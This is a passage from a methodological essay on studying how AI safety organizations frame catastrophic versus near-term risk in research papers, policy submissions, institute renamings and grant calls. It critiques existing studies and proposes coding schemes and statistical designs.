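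The search terms explain much of this. Statisticians call a method "robust" if it tolerates bad data, so that term brings in many papers by people with no link to AI safety organizations. "Existential" and "catastrophic" weren't search terms. Artificial superintelligence was among the AI terms, but the database search could find a paper on it only if the title, abstract or keywords also contained a variant of "safe", "robust" or "align". The review also left out forums and most preprints, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge.

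They also count privacy violations as a safety risk, while Roytburg and Miller's keywords put privacy under ethics. A paper on privacy could therefore be evidence of the breadth of safety research in their study and belong to the opposing ethics camp in Roytburg and Miller's. Neither result refutes the other, and neither measures how often authors warn of catastrophe.

Definitions also affect estimates of the field's size. ETO, a research-data project at Georgetown University, estimates in *Still a drop in the bucket* that researchers published about 45,000 safety-related articles between 2018 and 2023, around 2 percent of AI research.

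| Study | How papers were selected | Years | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and Miller | Keywords, then a language model, in twelve venues | 2020–2025 | 6,442, including ethics |
| *AI Safety for Everyone* | Database search and references, then human review | To November 2023 | 383 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | A language model, at three conferences | 2019–2026 | 2,328 |
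| ETO | A classifier, on a worldwide collection | 2018–2023 | About 45,000 |

Kasirzadeh explains in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Tech Policy Press) that the review was meant to test the narrative that equates AI safety with preventing extinction. The review is good evidence that this narrative misdescribes the peer-reviewed literature, but it can't show that the best-known safety organizations have equally broad concerns. The boundary between safety and ethics was already uncertain in 2020, when *AI safety*, an early survey by Juric, Sandic and Brcic, treated ethics as a branch of safety.

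### Which organization a paper belongs to

A trend across all safety papers mostly describes people outside the organizations being studied. The LessWrong post could link only 150 of 954 safety papers from 2026 (16 percent) to an organization or funder on its list, and it estimates that it missed about a tenth of the affiliations. A study of organizations has to start from affiliations, but these are messy. For example, Google DeepMind staff appear on 107 papers in the same data but led only 42.

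Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, offer the closest model. They compared 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities, published from January 2020 to March 2025. Each organization got credit in proportion to its share of the authors, so two OpenAI employees among four authors gave OpenAI half a paper. Applied to framing, the method gives an organization's catastrophic share as:

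share = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here w is the organization's fraction of a paper's authors, and c is 1 if the introduction is catastrophic and 0 if not.

Suppose a lab's name is on ten papers. Its staff make up 80 percent of the author list on the four papers they led and 10 percent on the other six. One of the four and five of the six have introductions that describe catastrophic risk. The share of papers with such introductions is 60 percent if every paper counts equally, 34 percent if each paper is weighted by the lab's share of its authors, and 25 percent among the papers the lab led. The last figure is probably the best guide to the lab's own framing, because lead authors usually have most control over the introduction. Weighting by author share treats a lead author and a minor contributor alike.

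Many researchers have two affiliations, but Strauss and colleagues assigned each author to only one institution, giving priority to the 11 they were tracking. Under that rule, someone who works at both Stanford and a small safety nonprofit counts only for Stanford, so a study of nonprofits needs to include them among its tracked institutions from the start. The database they used, OpenAlex, contained no Anthropic papers, so they had to collect those from the company's website.

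Strauss and colleagues found that corporate research had concentrated on alignment and testing before release, and say that ethics and bias research "now only receives attention from academic researchers". "Only" is too strong, since OpenAI published its study of fairness in ChatGPT in 2024. They also assigned each paper a single category based on its title and abstract, which identifies its topic but not how it describes risk. A paper on alignment may concern rude chatbots or the end of human control. A fall in the number of papers can also reflect secrecy. Google DeepMind's output dropped steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that it may be holding back research for competitive reasons.

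To measure change, a researcher would follow the same organizations over years and date each paper by its first public version. Papers in the NeurIPS proceedings of late 2022, for example, were submitted that spring, even though the proceedings came out around the time of ChatGPT's release. The researcher would also check whether the introductions to a lab's papers changed because its staff began to write differently or because it hired people who already wrote that way.

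### Comparing a paper with its announcement

Companies often announce a paper in a blog post. Strauss and colleagues excluded posts that only repeated a paper, which makes sense when counting research. But pairing a paper with its post is especially useful for studying framing, because the organization and the finding are the same while the audience differs. This comparison is cleaner than comparing OpenAI's publications with its web articles, which also differed in length and subject.

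Coders would label each abstract and each post separately, with the organization's name removed. Suppose that among 40 pairs, they label both texts catastrophic in 10, neither in 15, only the post in 12, and only the abstract in 3. The label then applies to 22 posts and 13 abstracts. Only the 15 pairs whose labels differ can show a difference between posts and abstracts. If audience made no difference, each of those pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur by chance about 3.5 percent of the time.

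A difference like that would suggest that the organization adjusts its warnings to its readers. It could also arise because communications staff wrote the posts and researchers wrote the abstracts, so the study should record who is named as an author on each. Companies probably write posts about their more striking papers, so the result might not apply to papers they publish without one.

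## Policy submissions and closeness to government

Unlike a blog post, a policy submission has a known reader, the government that asked for comments. It is dated and usually signed, and all respondents answer the same request in the same weeks. Submissions therefore make organizations easier to compare than their websites or papers do. Governments often publish all the replies, so an organization can't quietly rewrite its own later.

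US agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone and consider them before issuing the final version. They also publish requests for information to gather ideas before they have a proposal. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related requests from 10 federal agencies. After they removed attachments shorter than two pages, mass campaigns and unreadable files, 2,664 comments remained. Many organizations answered several requests, so a researcher can follow them over time.

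### How the request shapes the reply

The main weakness of submissions is that the government's request influences what organizations write. In February 2025 the Trump administration asked for comments on a planned AI Action Plan. According to NITRD, the federal office that collected them, the plan would set out the actions needed to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and keep burdensome requirements from hampering companies. An organization that wrote about American leadership was therefore partly answering the question, and one that left out extinction may have been as worried about it as before. The White House (2025) announced the publication of the comments in April with a statement that America "is, and must remain, the global leader in AI technology".

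Other governments have asked about quite different things. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared three consultations:

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 1 June–4 August 2023 | 20 February–27 March 2024 | 29 January–6 February 2024 |
| Subject | Responsible AI | AI models that anyone can download | Ethical and sustainable use of AI |
| Replies | 510, of which 447 are public | 326 | 73 |
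| Largest group | Individuals (36%) | Individuals (74%) | Academics (57.5%) |

The American request had 9 main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. A researcher who finds no mention of catastrophe in a reply has to check which questions it answered. The Australian consultation overlapped with the report of a royal commission on Robodebt, a government program that had unlawfully used algorithms to reclaim welfare payments. This gave respondents a vivid local example of near-term harm, which alone could have raised the share of near-term framing.

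The Colombian replies are of little use for studying organizations because the form didn't reliably record whom respondents represented, although it asked about their ethnicity, sex and disabilities. Even the Australian figures need care, because Aaronson and Moreno put trade associations at 6.7 percent of respondents in a table and 14.3 percent in the text. Counting the submissions again would be safer.

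Comments also follow the conventions of their genre. *DOCKET* (2026), a test of how well language models can imitate public comments, describes the language of the comment process as restrictive. In its data, companies write mainly about costs, law firms about an agency's legal authority and labor unions about safety. A nonprofit that fears extinction may likewise write about legal definitions, because an agency can act on those. The models tended towards the language of lawyers and agency staff. If more organizations draft their comments with AI, that alone could make their wording more alike.

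### Ten thousand comments on the AI Action Plan

The Action Plan request drew 10,068 comments between 6 February and 15 March 2025. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, a working paper from the Harvard Kennedy School, studied them in two ways. They read 45 closely, including 16 from large technology companies, and had a language model label all of them. The model gave each comment a type of organization and up to two of six "worldviews":

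| Worldview | Main concern |
|---|---|
| Accelerationist | Speed, competitiveness and less regulation |
| Responsible AI Advocate | Fairness, accountability and transparency |
| Open AI Innovator | Open-source models and shared data |
| Safety Advocate | Long-term and catastrophic risks from advanced AI |
| Public Interest AI | Public welfare, inclusion and civil liberties |
| National Security Hawk | AI as a strategic asset in defense and global competition |

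They concluded that industry mostly wanted American leadership and light regulation, while civil society emphasized trust, accountability and protection from harm. Industry largely did not advocate for safety, with Anthropic the notable exception. *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by the Washington think tank IFP, similarly found that developers of the most advanced AI tended to avoid discussing ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks.

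The finding about Anthropic is believable because people read the submissions behind it. But Carvão and colleagues also name Intel as a Safety Advocate because it proposed secure hardware and protections for private data. Their prompt defines that category in terms of catastrophe, and neither proposal has much to do with that. Only one nonprofit among the 45, the Center for AI Policy, campaigned mainly on catastrophic risk, and they don't quote it. The close reading therefore provides very little evidence about safety nonprofits, though it provides a lot about companies.

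The machine labels are harder to trust. Carvão and colleagues first compared labels from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models agreed on about 99 percent of organization types and 85 percent of worldviews. The agreement on organization type is less impressive because 97 percent of the comments in the final data (9,318 of 9,583) belong to "Civil Society".

The second figure depends on what counts as agreement, which the paper doesn't specify. Six worldviews make 15 possible pairs. Two models picking pairs at random would choose the same pair 1 time in 15 and share at least one label 9 times in 15. If the models chose the same pair 85 percent of the time, kappa is (0.85 − 0.07) / (1 − 0.07), or about 0.84. If they shared at least one label 85 percent of the time, kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.63. Both values would be lower if some worldviews were much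 more common than others. The team then changed the prompt and ran only Gemini, because it was cheaper, so neither number applies to the final labels.

A human review then corrected only "a few misclassifications". Both examples in the paper concern the type of organization, such as a Microsoft engineer's personal opinion that Gemini had filed under "Big Tech". The paper doesn't report how the worldviews Gemini assigned compare with those a person would have chosen, so the accuracy of those assignments is unknown.

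Gemini also discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague. One was a plea for data centers in Utah, and another called AI "a huckster scam". IFP was much stricter with the same comments, judging more than 90 percent of the 9,313 from individuals (over 8,300) to be extremely short and without substance. Any percentage that includes the public therefore depends heavily on whether hostile one-line comments are counted.

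"Civil Society" in the Harvard data includes individuals, nonprofits, universities, governments, trade groups and companies such as PepsiCo and JPMorgan Chase. Only about 755 comments came from organizations of any kind, and 265 of the labeled comments came from technology companies and investors, so organizations probably make up about a twentieth of "Civil Society". IFP found that around 95 percent of individual comments concerned AI and copyright, so the worldviews of "Civil Society" are mainly those of people worried about artists' work. Carvão and colleagues have published their data with finer tags, such as "Nonprofit" and "Academia", so others can separate these groups.

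### Why a safety group can turn into a "hawk"

The prompt has a fault that matters more for studies of change. It tells the model to choose "National Security Hawk" if a comment emphasizes American leadership in the context of international competition or the national interest. Suppose a safety nonprofit sends these two passages to the US government, one in 2024 and one in 2025:

> Developers should have to let the government test their most powerful models before release, because a model that escapes human control could kill a large part of humanity.

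> Developers should have to let the government test their most powerful models before release, because America will lose the AI race if its rivals can sabotage or steal its best systems.

The nonprofit demands the same law in both passages, but under the prompt the first counts as "Safety Advocate" and the second as "National Security Hawk". The second passage's second label could be either "Safety Advocate" or "Accelerationist". The latter is possible because the prompt lists "compete with China" and "maintain global dominance" as typical Accelerationist phrases. A graph of these labels over time would then show the organization moving out of the safety group, even though it had only changed its wording to appeal to the new administration.

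The prompt lists "containment" as a typical phrase of both Safety Advocates and National Security Hawks. The first group presumably means keeping an AI system from escaping, and the second means holding back a rival country. A model can often tell these apart from the context, and the prompt instructs it to look for the author's underlying priorities rather than rely on key phrases. But if a submission gives only a national security reason, the model has no other evidence of those priorities.

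Anthropic's submission shows this overlap, and Carvão and colleagues use it as an example of both worldviews. Anthropic proposed requiring developers to test their systems if there was evidence of "critical national security risks". It also wanted stricter export controls and asked the government to preserve the US AI Safety Institute. Anthropic justified all of these proposals on national security grounds, but the testing would equally suit someone whose main fear was loss of control.

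Other submissions to the same request show that single words are a poor guide to what an organization wants. A dictionary would count the investment firm True Ventures' proposed "SAFETY Act for AI" as safety language, although the act would limit companies' legal liability. It would count "an existential challenge to free societies" as catastrophic framing, although the Harvard research group on democracy that used the phrase was describing AI's power to manipulate voters.

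Carvão and colleagues studied a single request, so the fault has little effect on their comparison of companies in one month. But it would mislead anyone who used the same prompt to track organizations across administrations.

### Coding what an organization wants and why

The solution is to record the requested policy separately from its justification. IFP did part of this by using AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from 721 submissions by organizations and sort them into 20 topics. A recommendation could have several topics. IFP counted 721 recommendations on security (coincidentally the same as the number of submissions), 605 on evidence of risks and 194 on export controls.

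Even these topics mix demands with reasons. "Security" includes mandatory tests in which experts attack an advanced AI system to find its weaknesses. "Evidence of risks" includes standard tests that developers or outside auditors would have to run. Both topics also include support for a government institute that tests AI. An organization could move from one topic to the other by saying "security" instead of "risk".

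A better codebook would describe the demand by what somebody would have to do if the government agreed:

| Field | Examples of values |
|---|---|
| Action | Test models; report incidents; limit exports; fund research; pause training; repeal rules |
| Who must act | Developers; users of AI; a government agency |
| Force | Mandatory; voluntary; not stated |
| Harm to prevent | The severity and cause fields of the main codebook |
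| Who needs protection | Humanity; the nation; consumers or workers; companies; not stated |

The first three fields describe the demand, and the last two describe the reason for it. If possible, a coder should fill in the first three without seeing the reason, because people who have just read about extinction may see a demand as more drastic than it is. The two nonprofit passages above would get identical entries for action, actor and force, and would differ only in the harm and in who needs protection.

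A national security reason can still be catastrophic, as in a warning that terrorists could use AI to kill millions of Americans.

With both parts coded, a researcher can compare an organization's submissions from two years:

| | Same reason | New reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Same demand** | No change | The organization has probably adapted its argument to its reader |
| **Weaker demand** | It may be asking for what it thinks it can get | Its priorities may have changed |

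These readings are likely but could be wrong. An organization might keep making the same demand out of habit after its staff have stopped believing in the danger. But giving a new reason for the same demand is poor evidence that an organization has lost interest in catastrophic risk.

### What the government did with the comments

Organizations have more reason to adapt their wording if it influences policy. In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) compared the Action Plan comments with the finished plan. They used topic modeling, in which a program finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and counted how often different respondents used them. Individuals expressed strong concern about AI's impact on life, while other groups wrote more about its development. The plan mostly resembled the private sector's comments on security, policy and development.

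This resemblance is weak evidence that companies influenced the plan. The administration had announced its goal of AI dominance in January, and the request for comments repeated it. Submissions that echoed the request would have resembled the plan even if no official had read them.

IAPP's *AI in every home*, an analysis published by a professional association for privacy specialists, is more informative because it looks for differences. It examined about 755 comments from organizations. The plan included popular requests for education, energy infrastructure and cooperation with companies, but left out other common requests on copyright, a federal privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses. Only a few organizations had complained about "woke AI", yet the plan made the issue a top priority. The administration seems to have adopted mainly the requests it already agreed with.

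Aaronson and Moreno judged three consultations by a different standard, whether each government had shown how comments changed its policy, and were similarly disappointed. Colombia published its final plan six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure as the draft. The US acknowledged the comments but gave few details of what people had said. Australia did best. It explained which concerns had led to which measures and set up a temporary expert group, but Aaronson and Moreno still didn't consider the government truly responsive. These results don't rule out influence, since officials can use an idea without crediting it.

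Organizations that expect their comments to have little effect on policy may write them partly for journalists, members or donors, who can also read them once they are published. Donors are a special case because some nonprofits' comments resemble those of the companies that fund them.

Governments can also change organizations' vocabulary indirectly. Many respondents cited a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on managing AI risks. The Action Plan called for NIST to remove the guide's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. An organization that bases its next submission on a revised guide may use those words less without deciding to.

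### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

Government institutes are the AI safety organizations closest to government, since ministers choose their names and can change their tasks. In 2025 the British and American governments both removed "safety" from their institutes' names.

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the AI Security Institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". But in the same press release, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair said it had focused on security from the start.

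The government dropped one near-term harm, discrimination, but kept fraud and child abuse and set up a new team on criminal misuse. Biological weapons remained on the list as a potentially catastrophic risk. Coding this as a shift from near-term to catastrophic framing would therefore be a mistake. In all the remaining examples, a criminal, a terrorist or a hostile state causes the harm.

Ten days later Kyle (2025) described the same decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee on science and technology. He repeated the list of dangers almost word for word, but explained that other parts of his department would handle bias. He also added a risk that was missing from the press release. Citing the International AI Safety Report, he wrote that dangers might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing AI. A coder would enter "human misuser"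 as the cause in the press release and both "human misuser" and "the AI itself" in the letter.

The minister, the policy and the month were the same, so a change of belief probably doesn't explain the difference. Kyle was probably writing for a different reader, a member of Parliament whose job was to scrutinize his department. The letter was also more detailed, which may have left more room to discuss the future. In a formal statement to Parliament that day (Parallel Parliament, 2025), he said the name better reflected priorities that the team had "always focused on".

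The institute's later research was broader than the press release suggested. In December 2025 it published a study in which training language models to be politically persuasive made them up to 51 percent more persuasive but less accurate. That month it also reported that nearly a tenth of people in the UK used chatbots and similar systems for emotional purposes every week. It continued to study how models could help someone make biological weapons, and it funded research on keeping control of future systems. A count based on the institute's name or launch announcement would miss most of this range.

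In 2026 the AI Security Institute described its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", and developing and testing ways to reduce them. It didn't specify any harm or cause in that statement, and it mentioned security only in its own name. In July 2026 the government moved the institute from the technology department, which it was closing, to a new office under the prime minister. A researcher could use that date to test whether moving closer to the center of government changes how an institute writes.

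On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the U.S. Department of Commerce called the new center "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". NIST (2025), its parent agency, said the center would be industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems.

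MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but he also promised to keep AI secure. Carvao (2025), the lead author of the Harvard study, found this language somewhat contradictory and described the change as a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation.

Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that the center would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and would also look into foreign influence through rivals' AI systems. The center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek at the end of September, which fits the second task. The most useful word for a coder is "demonstrable", because it concerns the evidence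 for a risk rather than its severity. A warning about a deadly biological attack could therefore qualify, while one about a future superintelligence would not.

Organizations that want to work with the center therefore have a reason to cite experiments and leave out predictions. Their warnings would look more near-term on the evidence field without becoming milder. Experiments on AI systems have also become more common and more worrying, so the same shift could happen without government pressure.

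At least one advocacy group reacted to the renaming in the administration's terms. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an article for Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie presented the center as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". He said this reflected broad support for maintaining US leadership in AI. Under the Harvard prompt, the remark about US leadership could lead to him being classified as a National Security Hawk, although he was welcoming the survival of a safety institute.

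### The titles of the international summits

The titles of the international AI summits followed a similar path:

| Date | Place | Title |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park, UK | AI Safety Summit |
| May 2024 | Seoul | AI Seoul Summit |
| February 2025 | Paris | AI Action Summit |
| February 2026 | New Delhi | AI Impact Summit |

People often cite this list as proof that governments lost interest in safety. The mood at the Paris summit supports that view. Tech Policy Press' *Meeting the Paris Summit Goal for More Inclusive AI* describes the call for looser regulation and more investment as one of the summit's most resonant messages.

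But each summit had a different host, and hosts choose titles to suit their own goals, so the four titles could reflect either a worldwide trend or a series of national preferences. It would be more informative to code the statements that countries signed at each summit, and to follow what the same country said at all four. Kyle renamed the British institute three days after the Paris summit ended, so a change in organizations' language that spring could have resulted from the summit, the renaming, or the new US administration.

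### Security language in 25 texts

Some scholars describe the turn to national security as securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat serious enough to justify measures outside normal politics. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) studied securitization in 25 texts from US government bodies, technical organizations and the media. They applied 30 codes to the texts and counted how often each code appeared and which appeared together.

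Writing about security can be classified by whether it uses threat-based or risk-based language. In threat-based language, the author names an enemy and urges exceptional action. In risk-based language, the author describes possible harms without a clear enemy and proposes precautions that regulators can manage. Writing can also be classified by whether the author presents a nation or humanity as a whole as needing protection.

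Government bodies differed sharply. The table gives the share of all codings in each document that went to two of the codes:

| Document | Militarization | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order on AI, 2023 | 1.6% | 20.3% |
| Report of the National Security Commission on AI, 2019 | 10.7% | 3.3% |

The commission's report referred to China 696 times. In a Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security, militarization accounted for 43.7 percent of codings. Statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, instead presented humanity as what needs protection and described the risk as "catastrophic."

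Across the 25 texts, "catastrophic" occurred together with "control" 41 times and with "regulation" 19 times, but never with "militarization". This hints that catastrophic risk and military rivalry are discussed separately. If so, a safety organization that adopts the language of rivalry may leave out catastrophe even when its concerns stay the same. The evidence is modest because a few long documents can supply most of the word pairs in such a small collection.

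Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also suggest that threat-based texts were more common in Trump's first term and risk-based ones under Biden. They rightly call this inconclusive. The commission and the Research Service report both dealt with national security, so they would probably have mentioned rivals and armies under any president. Trump's 2020 order on the use of AI by federal agencies was mostly risk-based.

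Some of the study's classifications are debatable. It puts the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction in the threat-based group and the scientists' statements in the risk-based group. But the Center's sentence uses the word "risk", names no enemy and says only that the subject should be "a global priority". The study reports no inter-coder agreement, so it's hard to know whether other readers would have made the same choice. Its field for who needs protection is still worth borrowing, since it captures a difference that severity and date don't.

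### One organization, two governments

A fairly simple test of closeness to government is to compare what one organization tells two governments in the same months. Its staff almost certainly held the same beliefs about AI when writing to each. If it warns the UK government about loss of control and the US government about China, the difference is probably due to who would read the submission or what question it was answering.

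One suitable occasion was early June 2023, when organizations could comment on AI policy in the UK, the US and Australia at the same time. Organizations do respond to foreign governments' requests, as the American software company Salesforce did in Australia. The researcher would collect the submissions of every organization that wrote to at least two of the three governments, hide names and countries as far as possible, and code each demand and the reason given for it.

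The questions would still differ. One way to deal with this is to code the requests as well, and to look separately at warnings that no question invited. An organization that brings up extinction in reply to a question about audits has chosen to do so. Another is to compare safety organizations with universities and companies that answered the same requests but have no special interest in catastrophe. Take these invented shares of demands with a catastrophic reason:

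| | To the UK | To the US | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety organizations | 26% | 14% | 12 points |
| Other organizations | 9% | 4% | 5 points |

Safety organizations adapted more in percentage points but less in proportion, because their share was 46 percent lower in the US while other organizations' share was 56 percent lower. The researcher should choose the scale before seeing the results, or report both and say that which group adapted more depends on the scale.

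Authorship is another complication, because a large company's London office may write one submission and its Washington office the other. A company can also leave some arguments to its trade association. Tran and colleagues suspect such a division of labor, since companies cited mostly websites, while trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as companies did. Coding the associations' submissions too would show whether an argument missing from a company's submission appears in its association's instead.

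### Before and after a change of administration

The second test compares one organization's submissions before and after a change of government. The American consultation on downloadable models closed in March 2024, before Trump returned to office, and the one on the Action Plan closed in March 2025, after his return. Any organization that answered both can be used for this comparison.

A single pair of requests can't support much of a conclusion, because they had different subjects. Tran and colleagues used a design that helps with this. They wanted to know who cites what evidence, and found, for example, that civil society groups gave more than twice as many citations as companies in comments of equal length. Their model allowed each organization and each request to have its own typical level. Adapted to framing, it would be:

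ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁A + β₂ ln(L) + u + v

Here p is the probability that a demand comes with a catastrophic reason, A is 0 before the change of administration and 1 after it, and L is the length of the submission. u is the organization's general tendency to use catastrophic reasons, and v is the request's tendency to attract them. β₁ is the change to be measured. If it is −0.7, the odds of a catastrophic reason fall by about half, so an organization that gave one for 40 percent of its demands before the change of administration would give one for about 25 percent afterward.

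Including u matters because a few organizations can dominate an average. In Tran and colleagues' data, 38 of 779 commenters made 55 percent of all self-citations. Including v matters even more. Suppose v has a standard deviation of 0.8 across requests. With one request from each administration, this variation alone gives the estimated change a standard error of 0.8 × √2, or about 1.1, so a change of −0.7 couldn't be distinguished from chance. With 20 requests from each, the standard error from this source falls to about 0.25, and the same change would be detectable. More organizations or longer submissions wouldn't reduce this error, because each request belongs to only one administration.

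Even a clear change in β₁ could come from new events or new beliefs. Submissions to another government over the same two years provide a comparison, but the UK would be a poor choice because its own government moved from "safety" to "security" in February 2025. The introductions to the organization's research papers might be a better comparison, since its researchers were not writing for either administration.

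Some organizations also stop submitting comments. A nonprofit may not comment if it expects a new administration to ignore it, and one that expects a welcome may comment for the first time. The comparison should include only organizations that wrote to both administrations, so that a change in who comments isn't mistaken for a change in how organizations describe risk. The rest should be counted separately.

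## Grant calls and the influence of funders

Funders can have a more direct influence than officials on what AI safety organizations write, because funders pay for the work. Their grant calls show which risks they will pay people to study. Calls have deadlines, and applicants read them closely. The calls are good evidence of what a funder wanted at the time, though not of what its grantees believe.

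### Four calls on one coding sheet

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) is an early example. The web page is dated December 2015, but the first applications were due on 1 March that year. The institute wrote that creating AI at or above human level would be "the biggest event in human history" and might also be the last. It gave priority to research that would still matter if AI came to "greatly supersede current capabilities". It also listed privacy, autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and unemployment as suitable topics.

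Eight years later, the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, described the danger quite differently, as engineering failure. In its grant call *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF wanted AI systems that are "robust to extreme events", and named health care, criminal justice and finance among the areas where failures matter. It didn't mention extinction or loss of human control.

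In October 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, invited applications for grants on "systemic AI safety". This is the study of how the widespread use of AI could harm society, rather than how a single model behaves. The institute wanted to prepare for much wider adoption of AI "in the next 2-5 years".

The *Request for Proposals* (2025) from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, describes AI systems that "might pursue goals that no one gave them". Open Philanthropy wrote that the importance of avoiding such behavior will become "existential" as AI moves far beyond human abilities.

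With the fields from the codebook, the passages in which funders explain the risk look like this:

| | Future of Life Institute, 2015 | NSF, 2023 | UK systemic safety, 2024 | Open Philanthropy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned spending | About $6 million | $20 million | £8.5 million | About $40 million |
| Severity | Extinction; lesser harm | Not stated | Lesser harm | Loss of control |
| Date of the AI system | Soon; later | Existing | Existing or soon | Soon; later |
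| Cause | AI itself; misuser; institution | AI itself | AI itself; institution | AI itself |

Private organizations wrote the two calls that raise the possibility of catastrophe, and government bodies wrote the other two. In date order, catastrophic framing seems to disappear after 2015 and return in 2025, but the type of funder explains this pattern better than the date does. Showing a trend would require several calls from the same funder, continuing through 2026.

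The funders also overlap. Open Philanthropy and the foundation Good Ventures were partners in NSF's program. Open Philanthropy had also added $1,186,000 to the 2015 competition, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*. It therefore helped pay for research under three of the four calls. Open Philanthropy backed both the 2023 and 2025 calls, so the contrast between them is weak evidence that it became more worried.

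NSF and Open Philanthropy asked for some of the same research, such as ways to inspect the internal logic of trained models. NSF's examples of undesirable behavior include "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to what Open Philanthropy fears, but no dictionary of catastrophic words would catch the phrase. Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for new approaches to aligning superintelligence, and most of its favorite topics were experiments on language models. As with policy submissions, a coder should record the work a funder wants separately from the reason given for it.

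A researcher studying the British grants would find different descriptions of risk depending on which text they picked. In the first announcement, the AI Safety Institute wrote of "present and future harms". The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* presented the same grants as support for economic growth, and quoted the institute's chair on deepfakes and systems that fail unexpectedly. The guidance for applicants, *Examples of systemic AI safety projects and focus areas* (2024), used misinformation as its example. Training a model to be more factual was out of scope, and the institute instead wanted approaches such as building users' trust in legitimate sources.

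The institute funded work on models through other programs. Granted AI, a database of grants, says the institute's Alignment Project targets dangerous behavior in individual models. UKAuthority, a trade publication, reported in 2025 that a further fund would cover misuse, the control of AI systems and alignment with human intentions. A researcher who coded only the systemic grants would conclude that the institute cared mainly about near-term harm, and one who coded only the Alignment Project would conclude the opposite.

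### Selection, copying and adaptation

A grantee's language can come to resemble its funder's in three ways. Funders may select organizations that already agree with them, applicants may copy the call's language to improve their chances, and grantees may adapt what they write after the money arrives. The three differ in when the resemblance appears:

| Route | Before the call | Between call and award | After payment |
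|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Future grantees already resemble the funder | No change | No change |
| Copying | No special resemblance | Resemblance jumps in applications, including rejected ones | Resemblance lasts in texts about the project |
| Adaptation | No special resemblance | No change | Resemblance grows, even in texts unrelated to the project |

Funders can change how a field describes risk through selection, even if no organization changes what it says. If they give most of their money to groups that warn of extinction, those groups hire more writers and publish more, so their warnings make up a larger share of the field's output (a composition effect). The 2015 competition is probably a case of selection. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, Open Philanthropy decided to contribute after working closely with the institute while proposals came in. The institute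 had already published its call for proposals, so that grant can't have influenced the call's wording.

Copying a funder's language is partly compulsory for applicants. NSF returned proposals without review unless they had four sections with set headings, including "Safety Plan". The Future of Life Institute asked each applicant to explain why the project fitted the call. Open Philanthropy warned applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to its motivations. Researchers therefore have a good reason to mention superintelligence in such applications, even if they have never worried about it.

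Some copying from grant calls is almost word for word. In an NSF award abstract on the research site CPS-VO, the researchers promise systems "robust to extreme events and monitoring them for anomalous and unsafe behavior". All twelve words appear in the same order in NSF's call. Another passage in the abstract differs from the call by only two small words.

A program can measure this by listing every run of eight words in an abstract and counting how many also occur in the call. A 200-word abstract has 193 such runs, and the twelve-word phrase above accounts for five of them, or 2.6 percent. Earlier abstracts by the same authors provide a baseline, which should be close to zero. The measure misses paraphrases, so it gives a minimum.

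Applicants don't always adopt a funder's concerns about larger risks. *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, a project under the NSF program, is about keeping vehicles from hitting cars, cyclists and pedestrians. NSF referred to "user safety" when it announced $10.9 million in awards. Open Philanthropy's money supports the program, but neither text uses Open Philanthropy's language.

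The cleanest way to separate adaptation from selection is to compare applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers ranked the final proposals, so the applicants just above and just below the cutoff were probably similar. If the winners later used more of the funder's language on their websites and the losers did not, the funding is probably the reason. The comparison requires the funder to share its rankings, since rejected proposals are rarely public. A single competition also has few applicants near the cutoff.

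### "Hall of Mirrors"

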